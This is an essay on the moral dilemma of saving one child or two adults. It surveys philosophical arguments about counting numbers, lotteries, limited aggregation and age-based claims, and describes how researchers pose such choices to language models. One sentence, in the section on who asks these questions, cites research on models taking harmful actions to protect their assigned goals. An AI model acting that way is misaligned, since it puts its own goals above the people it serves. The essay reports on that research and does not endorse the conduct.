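# Saving one child or two adults: what forced choices reveal about the moral priorities of people and AI systems

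## What is the choice between one child and two adults meant to test?

The choice between one child and two adults is a thought experiment meant to test how someone ranks two things that both seem to matter, how many people live and how old they are. A child and two adults face death, and a rescuer can reach either the child or the adults in time, but not both. Philosophers have argued about similar choices since the 1960s, mostly with adults on both sides. Health economists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers put such questions to people and to computer models.

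An answer does not mean much until the details of the case are fixed. In the base case, all three people are strangers to the rescuer. Either rescue is certain to succeed, and anyone left behind is certain to die. Nobody, including the rescuer, is to blame for the danger. The rescuer cannot save all three and cannot walk away.

Each condition removes a reason for choosing that has nothing to do with number or age. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses most of these reasons. He imagines a drug supply that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. He then lists what people mean to exclude when they say that, "other things being equal", one should save the five. The one might be about to discover a wonder drug, so that many more lives depend on his. The doctor might have promised him the drug, or might be his parent. The one might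 also be a friend, and Taurek thinks a person may save a friend ahead of five strangers. He also sets aside the option of helping nobody, without arguing that it would be wrong.

In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett describes a case with the same numbers as the base case. Alan needs all of the medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. The medicine is easy to hand out, the rescuer has no special tie to anyone, and each person would lose the same thing by dying, thirty-odd years of good life. The base case can't meet that last condition, because a child normally has more years ahead than an adult. The child's age could therefore matter for several reasons. Someone who saves the child may be thinking of the years the child would lose, the few years the child has had, or something else that goes with being young.

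The condition about blame matters for both the people in danger and the rescuer. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, imagines that the five people in danger on a railway track are gangsters who tied a sixth person to the other track. Few people would then decide by numbers alone. She also imagines a surgeon whose five patients are dying because he poisoned them. If he fails to save them, he will have killed them, which is worse than only failing to save them.

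Questions that look like the base case often don't meet its conditions. In one scenario from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in AI models, a hospital director can fund either pain relief for 10 terminally ill children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adult lives a year. The children will die whatever the director does. A respondent might prefer the clinic because it helps more people, or because it saves lives rather than easing deaths, so the choice would reveal very little about how much a child's life counts.

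Once other reasons are set aside, number favours the adults, and age, if it counts at all, favours the child. This conflict makes the question useful, because someone who cares only about number and someone who cares only about age will answer differently. They would give the same answer if the choice were between two children and one adult. If it were between one child and one adult, number would favour neither. One child against two adults is the smallest case in which the two considerations conflict.

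### Rescue and sacrifice

Dilemmas that set one life against several take their format from the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man is on the other. Thomson later made the decision-maker a bystander at a switch.

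The base case is a rescue, in which the danger is already under way and the rescuer leaves someone to it. It differs from a sacrifice, in which the agent kills someone who would otherwise have lived, in order to save others. Thomson recognizes this difference in a footnote on Taurek, where she separates two questions: whether we may do something that harms one person to avoid harm to five, and whether we should save five in preference to saving one.

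*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the philosophical debate, opens with two cases that set one life against two. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is taking two badly injured men to hospital and notices a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two would die if the worker stopped to free him, and it seems permissible to drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto the trapped man. Pushing it seems wrong, even though two men live and one dies in both cases.

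Foot argues that people owe one another both aid and non-interference, and that the duty not to injure is stricter. When a doctor must give a scarce drug either to five patients or to one, the choice is only about whom to aid, and Foot thinks the doctor should save the five. Killing a man to make a life-saving serum from his body means injuring one person to aid others, and for Foot the number saved no longer decides the question. She also objects to a hospital saving five patients by manufacturing a gas if the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. His death would be of no use to anyone, so her objection is not just revulsion at using someone's body.

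The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Most deontologists, who believe some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome, accept it. The philosophy paper *Letting Climate Change* notes that the doctrine can explain why killing one person is harder to justify than letting two others die. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reject the doctrine.

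Asking whether someone would sacrifice one person to save others tests their views on killing as well as whose lives they would put first. A woman who refuses to kill one child to save two adults may think the child's life outweighs the adults' lives. Or she may object to killing anyone, whatever their age, and would also refuse to kill one adult to save two children. Similarly, a man who would carry two adults out of a fire and leave a child behind might still refuse to kill a child to save them.

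The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts how the philosopher Frances Kamm shows that doing nothing carries weight of its own. Suppose there are five people on each track. The bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone, but he would be free to turn it if not harming had no priority over helping. A rescuer with five people drowning on the left and five on the right may save either group.

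This is not a simple ban on killing one person to save more. Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, although he kills one person by doing so, but she changed her mind in 2008. Foot's tram driver kills someone whichever way he steers, so he has the same kind of duty to the people on both tracks. In that respect he resembles a rescuer, as does the self-driving car in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom such a car should spare in a crash.

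Another reason for caution is that age may not matter by the same amount in every setting. Shelly Kagan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, objects to the assumption that each moral factor adds or subtracts its own separate amount, and Kamm holds that a feature can have different effects in different contexts. If they are right, a child might count for more than an adult when a doctor hands out a drug, but for exactly as much as an adult when the question is whom one may kill.

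### Three people who save the adults

A forced choice presents two outcomes and requires the answerer to select one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI models prefer, describes this as a common technique for both people and models. The study's own question ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B", so the answerer cannot reply "neither", "equal" or "undecided". Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless accept that someone may have no settled preference between some pairs of outcomes.

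Imagine three people, Nora, Omar and Ruth, who face the base case in this form. They all save the adults.

Nora thinks that every life counts the same, so she would save two people over one, whatever their ages. Between one child and one adult, she would have no reason to prefer either, but a forced choice would still make her name one.

Omar thinks a child counts 1.5 times as much as an adult. This number is a weight, which measures how much one consideration counts against another when more of one can make up for less of the other. It is also an exchange rate between lives, since Omar treats one child as equal to one and a half adults. He compares the number of adults with 1.5 times the number of children and saves the group with the higher figure. In the base case, he saves the two adults because 2 is more than 1.5. Three adults and two children are tied at 3. With eleven adults and ten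 children, he saves the children because 15 is more than 11.

Ruth always saves the larger group. She considers age only when the groups are the same size, and then she saves the children. She would save eleven adults over ten children, and 1,001 adults over 1,000 children. For her, number has lexical priority over age, which means that no amount of the lower consideration can outweigh the higher one. "Lexical" is short for "lexicographical", which Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains by the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

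No fixed exchange rate between children and adults describes Ruth's preferences. At a rate of exactly 1, she would have no preference between saving one child and saving one adult, but she does. Any rate above 1 gives the wrong answer once the groups are large enough. At 1.01, for instance, 200 children count as much as 202 adults and should be saved over 201 adults, but Ruth would save the adults. As Rawls notes in a footnote, a continuous utility function (a scoring rule without jumps) cannot in general represent a lexical order.

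These answers reflect different priority orderings, which rank moral considerations by which one prevails when they conflict. Ruth ranks number first and age second, while Nora considers only number. Omar's ordering is harder to state, because number prevails for him when the choice is between two adults and one child, but age prevails when it is between eleven adults and ten children. He uses the same weight in both cases, but which consideration prevails also depends on the size of the groups. "Omar puts number before age" is therefore true in the base case and false in general.

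Rawls found the same difficulty in choosing principles of justice for a whole society, and he called it the priority problem. Two people can accept the same principles and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh them differently. He therefore called the assignment of weights "an essential and not a minor part of a conception of justice". The weights can also vary with the circumstances. Rawls represents them with curves through combinations that a person judges equally just, and a curve's slope changes as one principle is more fully met and the other less. Omar's rate of 1.5 might likewise hold for one child and drop when there are hundreds.

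Rawls admitted that absolute priority seems to offend "our sense of moderation". Someone who gave age lexical priority over number would save one child and leave a million adults. Also, if nobody can ever fully satisfy the first principle in the order, the later ones never apply. Ruth's rule avoids this problem only because her concern for children can decide between groups of the same size. Rawls did rank equal liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic and social inequalities, but he thought that a lexical order was in general an approximation.

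### Who asks, and what for

Philosophers use such cases to test principles. "Save the greater number" implies that one should save the two adults, and anyone who finds that answer unacceptable has a reason to reject or amend the principle. When possible, philosophers compare two cases that differ in only one feature. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who intends to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Philosophers treat the verdict as evidence about what is right, so a well-argued minority answer can count for more than a popular one.

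Health economists need a numerical weight for age. A health service with a fixed budget has to choose between treatments that help patients of different ages, and it can't build an age preference into its calculations without such a weight. Nora, Omar and Ruth would look identical in a survey that contained only the base case, so an economist would have to vary the size of the groups to tell them apart. Psychologists want to describe how people judge, which they can do without deciding who is right. They study what changes people's answers, including things that shouldn't, such as the order of the options.

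AI researchers use this choice to find out what a language model favours. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. Researchers give the model the dilemma in writing and ask for "A" or "B". They often repeat the question with the options in both orders, because the reply can change from one run to the next.

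Researchers pose these choices for different reasons. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gives chatbots crash dilemmas because AI may be used in self-driving cars. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), some studies infer a model's priorities from its choices when values conflict, to predict risky behaviour. In medicine, the concern is that one widely used model would apply the same priorities to patients who would otherwise see doctors with differing priorities. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) therefore estimates the priorities of models and physicians from 50 clinical dilemmas in which either recommendation is medically reasonable.

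These researchers do not all ask the same kind of question, even when their questions involve the same numbers of people. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world and ask which one the model would prefer, without anyone having to rescue or kill. A model might prefer the world in which two adults survive and a child does not. Foot's distinction gives a reason to doubt that it would choose the same way if it had to bring one of those outcomes about.

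## Is there a moral reason to save the larger number?

Most moral philosophers would say yes, at least when the rescue costs the rescuer little and the people in danger differ in no other way. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, reports this agreement but finds the duty to save the larger number surprisingly hard to justify. The difficulty does not depend on age. In Doggett's case, the medicine can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If all three are the same age, anyone who thinks the rescuer must save Bob and Christine is relying on number alone.

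### Worse for whom?

Taurek denies that the numbers give the rescuer any reason to save the larger group. He begins with a case in which the one person, David, owns the drug that could save either him or five strangers. Taurek thinks David may take all of it. The strangers have no claim on the drug, so he violates nobody's rights. If they told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for David, and each stranger's death is worse for that stranger.

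Now suppose the drug belongs to a rescuer. Taurek argues that if David may put his own survival first, the rescuer may also put David's survival first, unless the rescuer has promised the drug to the others or has some other special duty to them. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes, compares the rescuer to an accomplice. An act David may do alone does not become wrong because he needs help with it. The rescuer therefore has no duty to save the five.

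Taurek rejects the obvious reply that five deaths involve five times the loss, because nobody suffers this total. Each of the five loses one life, and the deaths of the other four do not make his loss greater. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If a fire threatened six objects that Taurek valued equally, he would save five rather than one, because their value to him adds up. With people, he cares about what each stands to lose. He has equal concern for all six and no reason to prefer either group, so he would toss a coin, even with fifty people on one side. Doggett takes this to be what Taurek himself would do, and doubts that Taurek thinks every rescuer must do it.

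Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in a 1967 note, *Who is Wronged?*. In her example, which Woollard (2014) retells, five people are stranded on one rock and one person on another, and a boat can reach only one rock before high tide. As Taurek reports her view, if a rescuer gives a drug to one person instead of five, none of the five can complain of being wronged. In the smaller case, this means a rescuer who saves Alan does not wrong Bob or Christine. There might still be a reason to save Bob and Christine, because people can have good reasons to do things they do not owe to anyone in particular.

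Taurek also accepts that some rescuers should save the larger number. A Coast Guard captain commands a publicly owned ship and may have a duty to sail to the end of an island where most people are waiting. Taurek traces this duty to a policy that everyone could have accepted in advance. Suppose Alan, Bob and Christine had bought the medicine together without knowing which of them would need the full dose. A policy of saving two would have given each a 2/3 chance of survival, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss. This reasoning fails if Alan knew from the start that he would need the full dose. But a public health service could have a reason to count lives even if Taurek is right about private rescuers.

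### Parfit's replies

The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied the following year in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), attacking the step from what David may do to what a rescuer may do. Most people think David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. This permission is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting, so it does not let a stranger favour David.

Without this restriction, Taurek's reasoning also applies to very unequal losses. Many people think a man may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life. If everyone had that permission, a rescuer with nothing to lose could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit expects that few others will. Parfit also points out that Taurek never discusses agent-relative permissions, let alone argues against them.

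They also help with the question "Worse for whom?" Taurek assumes that preferring the worse of two outcomes is a moral failing. Since David does nothing wrong in preferring to live, Taurek concludes that the deaths of the five cannot be the worse outcome. Parfit rejects the assumption. He argues that David can admit that five deaths are worse than one and still prefer his own survival, because the better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from him.

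Parfit agrees that nobody feels the combined pain of fifty people with headaches, but he thinks this is irrelevant. A woman who has fifty headaches over her lifetime suffers more than if she had one, although she never feels them all at once. Since we can add up the suffering within her life, Parfit sees no reason why we can't add up the suffering of fifty people with one headache each. He sees no more reason to require that one person feel the whole sum than to require that she feel it all at one moment.

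This comparison works less well for deaths, because nobody can lose two lives. Parfit's argument from equality applies to deaths more directly. Taurek had suggested that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit thinks the policy follows from equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Chappell (2025) makes a similar argument in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*. Critics of utilitarianism often say that adding up harms ignores that people are separate. Chappell replies that separate people have independent value, so it is five times worse for five people to be tortured to death than for one. By the same reasoning, Christine's death must make things worse even if Bob is going to die anyway.

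### Balancing one life against another

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon want to defend saving the larger number without adding people's losses together. In Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, a principle is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so Bob and Christine cannot object as a pair.

Kamm and Scanlon's argument, as Doggett presents it, adds one sick person at a time. If only Alan is ill, the rescuer must save him. If Alan and Bob are both ill and the rescuer can save only one, their claims balance and he may save either. Then Christine falls ill too, and the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If he may still choose either option, Christine can complain that he is deciding just as he would have without her. Her life matters as much as Alan's or Bob's, so her claim has to make a difference.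 Kamm and Scanlon conclude that her claim breaks the tie, so the rescuer must save Bob and Christine.

Doggett does not think Christine has this complaint. If the rescuer chooses Bob's side, he now has to save Christine as well, so her presence does affect what he must do. Doggett also imagines a fourth person, Diane, joining Bob and Christine. Under the rule "save the larger group", the rescuer would save the same side as before, yet nobody would say the rule ignores Diane.

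Otsuka (2000) raises a different objection in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*. Bob and Christine each have a claim exactly as strong as Alan's, so a rescuer who compares Alan with each of them in turn finds a tie both times. Christine's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Bob's, which means the argument depends on the claim of a group after all.

One could avoid combining their claims by saying that Alan's and Bob's cancel out, which leaves only Christine's. Doggett finds this very odd. If equal claims always cancelled, there would be no reason to save anyone when only Alan and Bob were ill. The claims would therefore have to start cancelling when Christine falls ill, and it is hard to see why her illness should remove the reason to save Bob.

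The Argument for Best Outcomes compares outcomes instead of claims. Saving only Bob would be as good as saving only Alan. Saving both Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So saving both must also be better than saving only Alan. Gustafsson defends this argument as one that does not add up different people's well-being. But *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* (2008) credits Otsuka with pointing out that the argument shows only that saving the two is better, and that a further premise is needed to make it a duty. Taurek would reject the first step, because he does not accept that one outcome can be as good as another without being so for someone.

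The argument also seems to prove too much. In a case from Doggett, a rescuer can save either Fred's life or George's, and saving George would leave enough medicine to save Helga's finger. The same reasoning implies that he should save George's life and Helga's finger. Doggett thinks he may still save Fred, and Kamm agrees, because it would be disrespectful to deny Fred his chance of living for the sake of a finger. *How to count sore throats* defends a similar explanation: a coin toss would give each of the two people in mortal danger a 50% chance, and no number of sore throats can outweigh the loss of that chance. Doggett replies that nobody has said how large an extra loss must be before it can break a tie, and he concludes that the rescuer may save Alan. His point is fair, but Christine stands to lose as much as Alan does, so if any extra loss can break a tie, hers can.

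Kamm returned to Otsuka's criticism in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), where she examines what balancing and tie-breaking involve. *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* takes a simpler approach and allows the rescuer to add claims together. It argues that the rescuer can do this while respecting people as separate individuals and without becoming a consequentialist.

Refusing to add claims can also lead to inconsistency. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004) describes four people who cannot move any of their limbs, and a rescuer with three pills. For three of them, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. The fourth regains one limb with each pill. A rescuer who compares patients in pairs will prefer to give each pill to someone who would regain two limbs rather than one, so he gives one to each of the three. But he will also prefer to give all three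 pills to the fourth patient, who would regain three limbs when nobody else could regain more than two, so whichever way he distributes the pills, he prefers another.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen (2014) rejects Otsuka's argument but offers a repaired version of it against Taurek. Otsuka admits that people who add claims may also run into circles. His example relies on patients who would gain different amounts, so it creates no circle among Alan, Bob and Christine, but it does make a general ban on adding claims harder to defend.

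### Giving everyone a chance

A rule of saving the larger group gives Alan no chance at all. A coin toss gives each side a 1/2 chance, but the odds would be the same without Christine. A lottery weighted by group size gives Alan a 1/3 chance and Bob and Christine a 2/3 chance, so Alan could still be saved and Christine's presence affects the odds. John Broome first considered such a lottery in 1984, without endorsing it, according to *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?*.

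Jens Timmermann proposed a version in 2004 that gives the same odds without assigning any weight to groups. The rescuer draws one of the three names, each with a chance of 1/3. If he draws Alan's, he saves Alan. If he draws Bob's, he saves Bob, and he must then save Christine too because he can. If he draws Christine's, he must likewise save Bob. Bob therefore has a 2/3 chance of being saved, 1/3 from his own name and 1/3 from Christine's. Against five people, Alan's chance would be 1/6.

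| Rule | Alan's chance | Bob and Christine's chance | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Draw one of three names | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Scanlon, whom Doggett quotes, agrees with defenders of the weighted lottery that each person's presence is a reason to save that person. But he thinks that once the rescuer has taken all these reasons into account, they favour saving the two, and the rescuer has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. Parfit sees some value in giving everyone an equal chance, but he thinks the extra lives outweigh it. Being the one person on the smaller side is bad luck, and a lottery can only pass that bad luck on to someone else.

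The value of giving each group an equal chance may depend on how large the groups are. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that numbers count, but that a coin toss might still be right when the choice is between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. The difference is one life, as it is in a choice between one person and two, but saving two people instead of one doubles the number of survivors, while saving 1,000,001 instead of 1,000,000 hardly changes it. Fairness to the one person is therefore a weaker reason to toss a coin than fairness to the million.

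Someone who follows Timmermann's lottery rule may appear to waver when she faces the same forced choice repeatedly. If she draws one of the three names at random each time, she will save the two in about two-thirds of her answers, even though she is following the rule exactly.

### Which claims add up

Adding claims without limit also has a problem, because enough mild headaches would outweigh a life. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a form of limited aggregation that avoids this result. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would otherwise be. The rescuer ignores any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one, then adds up the rest, weighted by strength, and satisfies the group of claims with the largest total. *On Limited Aggregation* credits Scanlon with the term "relevant" to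 describe claims that are close enough in strength to compete with one another.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) treats a weaker claim as close enough to the strongest one to count if the person who has it may help himself rather than a stranger with the strongest claim. A man who is about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if he could have saved a stranger's life instead, so preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so preventing headaches can't take priority over saving a life, however many there are.

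Many people seem to share these judgments. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% agreed with him about both paraplegia and headaches. Another 31% would save the life however many cases of paraplegia they could prevent instead. He warns that the sample is not representative. Critics have raised objections to limited aggregation that some consider decisive, and Steuwer develops a new version of the view in response in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*.

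The choice between saving Alan and saving Bob and Christine is an easy case for limited aggregation. All three claims are equally strong, so they all count, and two outweigh one. If a child takes Alan's place, the child's age may make that claim stronger. Bob's and Christine's claims would still pass Voorhoeve's test, since an adult is surely permitted to save his own life rather than a child's. Even someone who doubts that paraplegia is close enough to death to count can accept this. Excluding the adults' claims would mean treating an adult's death as being as minor compared with a child's as a headache is compared with a death.

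Limited aggregation therefore adds the two adults' claims together, and the child comes first only if the child's claim is more than twice as strong as either adult's.

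## Does a child have a stronger claim to be saved than an adult?

Several reasons support giving a child a stronger claim, but not all of them are strong enough to change the choice in the base case of one child against two adults. If a child counts for less than twice as much as an adult, as with Omar's weight of 1.5, saving the two adults is still favored, just as it would be if age were used only to break ties.

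### The years a child would lose

A child who dies usually loses more life than an adult does. On the deprivation account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good years they would otherwise have had. Solberg and Gamlund (2016) explain in *The badness of death and priorities in health* that an earlier death is therefore generally worse.

The answer in the base case then depends on the adults' ages. Suppose everyone who survives will live in good health to 80. A child of 8 would lose 72 years. Two adults of 40 would lose 40 years each, or 80 together, so the rescuer should save them. Two adults of 50 would lose only 60 years together, so the rescuer should save the child. The losses are equal when both adults are 44, since each would lose 36 years.

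Harris (1985) does similar sums in *The Value of Life*, assuming a life span of 70. Saving one 15-year-old preserves 55 years of life, and saving two 45-year-olds preserves 50. He finds it "invidious" to sacrifice the two for the extra five years. Doing so would mean ignoring the hopes and plans of middle-aged people whenever someone young enough is on the other side. Harris also thinks we would not normally prefer a 15-year-old to a single 45-year-old, so he sees no reason to prefer the 15-year-old to two. But anyone who counts years will reject that premise, because the 15-year-old has more years left.

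He also objects to adding up small gains. Giving 121,000 people one more month each yields more life than giving 1,000 people ten more years each, so someone who counts only years must choose the extra month. This is a serious problem for planning a health service. It matters less in the base case, where everyone would lose decades. A supporter of limited aggregation could also dismiss the one-month gains as too small to outweigh the ten-year gains.

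Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a continuous rate *r*, a span of *T* years is worth (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* years today. At 3 percent, the child's 72 years are worth about 29.5. Two adults of 50 have 30 years left each, worth about 19.8 per adult and 39.6 together. Discounting at this rate therefore favors the adults, whereas the undiscounted total favors the child, by 72 years to 60. With discounting, the two sides are equal when the adults are just over 60.

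This happens because most of the child's advantage lies far in the future. The child's 42 extra years, compared with an adult of 50, add less than ten discounted years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, no life, however long, can be worth more than 33.3 discounted years, so two adults with 24 years left each would outweigh someone who would live forever.

Solberg and Gamlund list three common reasons for discounting health benefits: the future is uncertain, people care less about benefits that come later, and health care will improve. None of them applies easily to a rescue. In the base case, the rescue is certain to work, and a year of life at 70 will be worth as much to the child, when it comes, as it would be to either adult. Better treatments in the future may affect when a government should spend its money, but the rescuer has to act now.

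### How much of the future belongs to a young child

Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account gives a different reason to count a young child's death as a smaller loss. On this account, how bad a death is depends on how many good years the person loses and how strongly they are connected to their future self through memories, beliefs, intentions and expectations. A newborn has hardly any such connections. Solberg and Gamlund suggest a scale from 0 to 1 for how far someone's future belongs to them, reaching 1 at about age ten.

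They give an infant a value of 0.5 for illustration, so an infant who would have lived to 86 loses 43 weighted years, while a 15-year-old loses 71. With a life span of 80, a newborn loses 40 weighted years, the same as a 40-year-old. Two 40-year-olds would therefore have twice the newborn's claim.

An eight-year-old has a much stronger psychological connection to their future than a baby does. If the weight given to this connection rises evenly from 0.5 at birth to 1 at age ten, it is 0.9 at age eight, and the child's weighted loss is about 65 years. This raises the age at which two adults together have a claim equal to the child's only from 44 to about 48. McMahan's account therefore makes very little difference for a schoolchild, although it makes a great deal of difference for a baby.

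One may object that the baby will be fully connected to those years when she lives them. She will enjoy her thirtieth birthday no less because she can't look forward to it now. McMahan answers that a being with no connection to its future loses something that "might just as well have belonged to someone else". This seems right for an early fetus, but it is less clear how much it reduces the loss to a child who already knows her parents.

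### The years a child has not had

The fair innings argument is based on how many years people have already lived. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind it that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, and that anyone who dies before reaching it has been cheated. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes Kappel and Sandøe, who compare extending old people's lives instead of young people's to giving money to the rich instead of the poor.

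Harris's version of the fair innings argument sets the threshold at about 70. People above it have had their share, and further years are a bonus that they may have to give up so that someone younger can live. People below it all have an equal claim, so a child of 8 has no priority over an adult of 40, and Harris would choose between them by lot. He also wants as many people as possible to have the chance of a fair innings, which favours two such adults over one child. If the adults were 75, the child would come first, apparently however many adults there were.

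Harris saw that the threshold is hard to defend. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for dialysis can argue that 40 years is a much fairer share of life than 30. The same argument works at any age, so it leads to always saving the younger person. A possible reply compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, giving someone four minutes is no fairer than giving them three, because neither is long enough to finish. Harris grants this some force but points out that people value the distance they cover as well as finishing.

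The philosopher Michael Lockwood accepted the conclusion that Harris wanted to avoid. According to Tsuchiya's *QALYs and ageism* (2000), Lockwood dropped the threshold and argued that it is inequitable for someone to die young while an older person, who has already had more life, lives longer still. This argument gives a child priority over any one adult, but it cannot settle a choice between one child and two adults without a measure of how much stronger the child's claim is.

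Williams measured life in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. He gave extra weight to people who can expect fewer QALYs than a fair innings and less weight to those who can expect more. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of "preferred" health care decision rules*, took Williams's figure of 61 QALYs as the fair innings for British men and divided it by the lifetime total that people of each age could expect. The resulting weights fall from 0.93 at birth to 0.83 at age 80, so a newborn counts only about 1.12 times as much as an 80-year-old.

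These weights are small because they assume that everyone will survive to a normal age for their group, which people about to die will not. Tsuchiya explains that in a life-saving case, the younger patient gets a higher weight because she will die soon without treatment. A child who dies at 8 will have had at most 8 QALYs, and an adult who dies at 40 will have had at most 40. Dividing 61 by each number gives the child five times the adult's weight for the first year gained. The weight shrinks with each further year. Adding up all the years to age 80 gives the child a claim about 3.3 times as strong as the adult's (the ratio of the natural logarithms of 80/8 and 80/40), which is enough to outweigh the claims of two such adults.

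Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that age is a poor guide to who has had a good share of life. He imagines one person in good health, who gains 0.95 QALYs a year, and another in much worse health from birth, who gains 0.6. By 57, the healthier person has had more QALYs than the other will have had by 90. Poverty, racism and disability discrimination create similar gaps. Giving old people low priority therefore risks penalising people society has already treated unfairly.

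This objection has much less force when one of the people is a child. Someone who dies at 2 has had at most two good years, however privileged the family. Davies concludes that if age should count at all, it should raise the priority of the young rather than lower that of the old. He would also set the age limit for "young" fairly low, because by 20 people's lives have had time to diverge. He does not say how much extra weight a child should get.

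### Adolescents before infants

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, combine several of these concerns in what they call the complete lives system, which covers treatments such as donor organs and vaccines. They favour younger people, people who will live longer if treated, and plans that save more lives. They would use lotteries to choose between similar patients and, in a public health emergency, favour people whose work saves others.

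Persad and colleagues give the highest priority to people aged about 15 to 40, and less to anyone younger or older. They think it is worse for a 20-year-old woman to die than for a two-month-old girl, even though the baby has lived for less time. They argue that an adolescent's death wastes years of education and parental care, and that adolescents can form long-term plans that they need a complete life to carry out.

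An eight-year-old is below the age of highest priority, so two 30-year-olds would come first on both age and number. If the adults were 65, the child would come first on age, but the adults would still come first on number. Persad and colleagues weigh such considerations against each other and reject a strict ranking, but they do not specify how much of one outweighs another. For instance, they call it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old with 60 years left to live or three 70-year-olds with ten years each.

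Giving adolescents priority is hard to reconcile with the system's principle of favoring people who have had the least life. A young child has received little education because she is young, and the system ranks her lower partly for that lack of education. Persad and colleagues do not always count the amount invested. They would treat poor adolescents like rich ones, because injustice explains the difference in investment. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they reply to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who also rank adolescents above infants but on a different basis.

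Davies also reports an objection from Hirose and Bognar. If a complete life lasts 70 years and the goal is to have as many complete lives as possible, a doctor should give a 69-year-old one more year rather than a 20-year-old another 49. Davies doubts that Persad and colleagues would accept this. They probably care about both how many people reach a complete life and how far others fall short of one, but then they need to say how much each shortfall counts.

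### Who depends on whom

Adults have a duty to protect children, who cannot look after themselves. This is a good reason to swim to a child first if the adults can stay afloat for a while. In the base case, though, the adults will die without help as surely as the child. Parents and teachers also have duties to particular children, but the rescuer is a stranger to all three. Most of the usual reasons for helping a dependent child first therefore do not apply in this case.

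Dependence can also favour the adults, because they may have children who rely on them. Harris describes a choice between a 40-year-old mother of three and a friendless widower of 70, and he expects many readers to prefer the mother partly because of her family. Persad and colleagues object to favouring people with dependants. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered dependants and social worth when allocating dialysis machines, and critics attacked them for preferring parents and churchgoers.

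Counting the grief of those left behind raises the same problem. A blog post called *An Ageless Hypothetical* argues that saving one 10-year-old is worth saving at least 100 people of 80, and probably more like 1,000, because the child loses more years, those years are healthier, and the child's family will grieve more and for longer. By the post's figures, the child has 69 years left and an 80-year-old has nine, a ratio of less than eight. Health and grief would have to multiply this by about 13 to reach even 100. If grief accounts for much of that increase, a child with no family has a far weaker claim. Solberg and Gamlund make this objection to valuing lives only for other people's sake, because doing so would neglect orphans and people without friends.

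### Equal worth at every age

Harris also presents an argument against giving age any weight. On this argument, everyone who wants to go on living values "the rest of our lives", and normally nobody knows how long that will be. A person of 17 and a person of 70 suffer the same injustice if someone cuts their life short against their wishes. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55. He thinks it would be wrong for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!" and rank the students by date of birth.

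If the child and each adult have equal claims, anyone who thinks numbers count should save the two adults in the base case. Harris also counts lives, after rejecting counting years. But his argument rests on the wish to go on living, so it applies better to an eight-year-old than to a newborn, who can hardly have such a wish.

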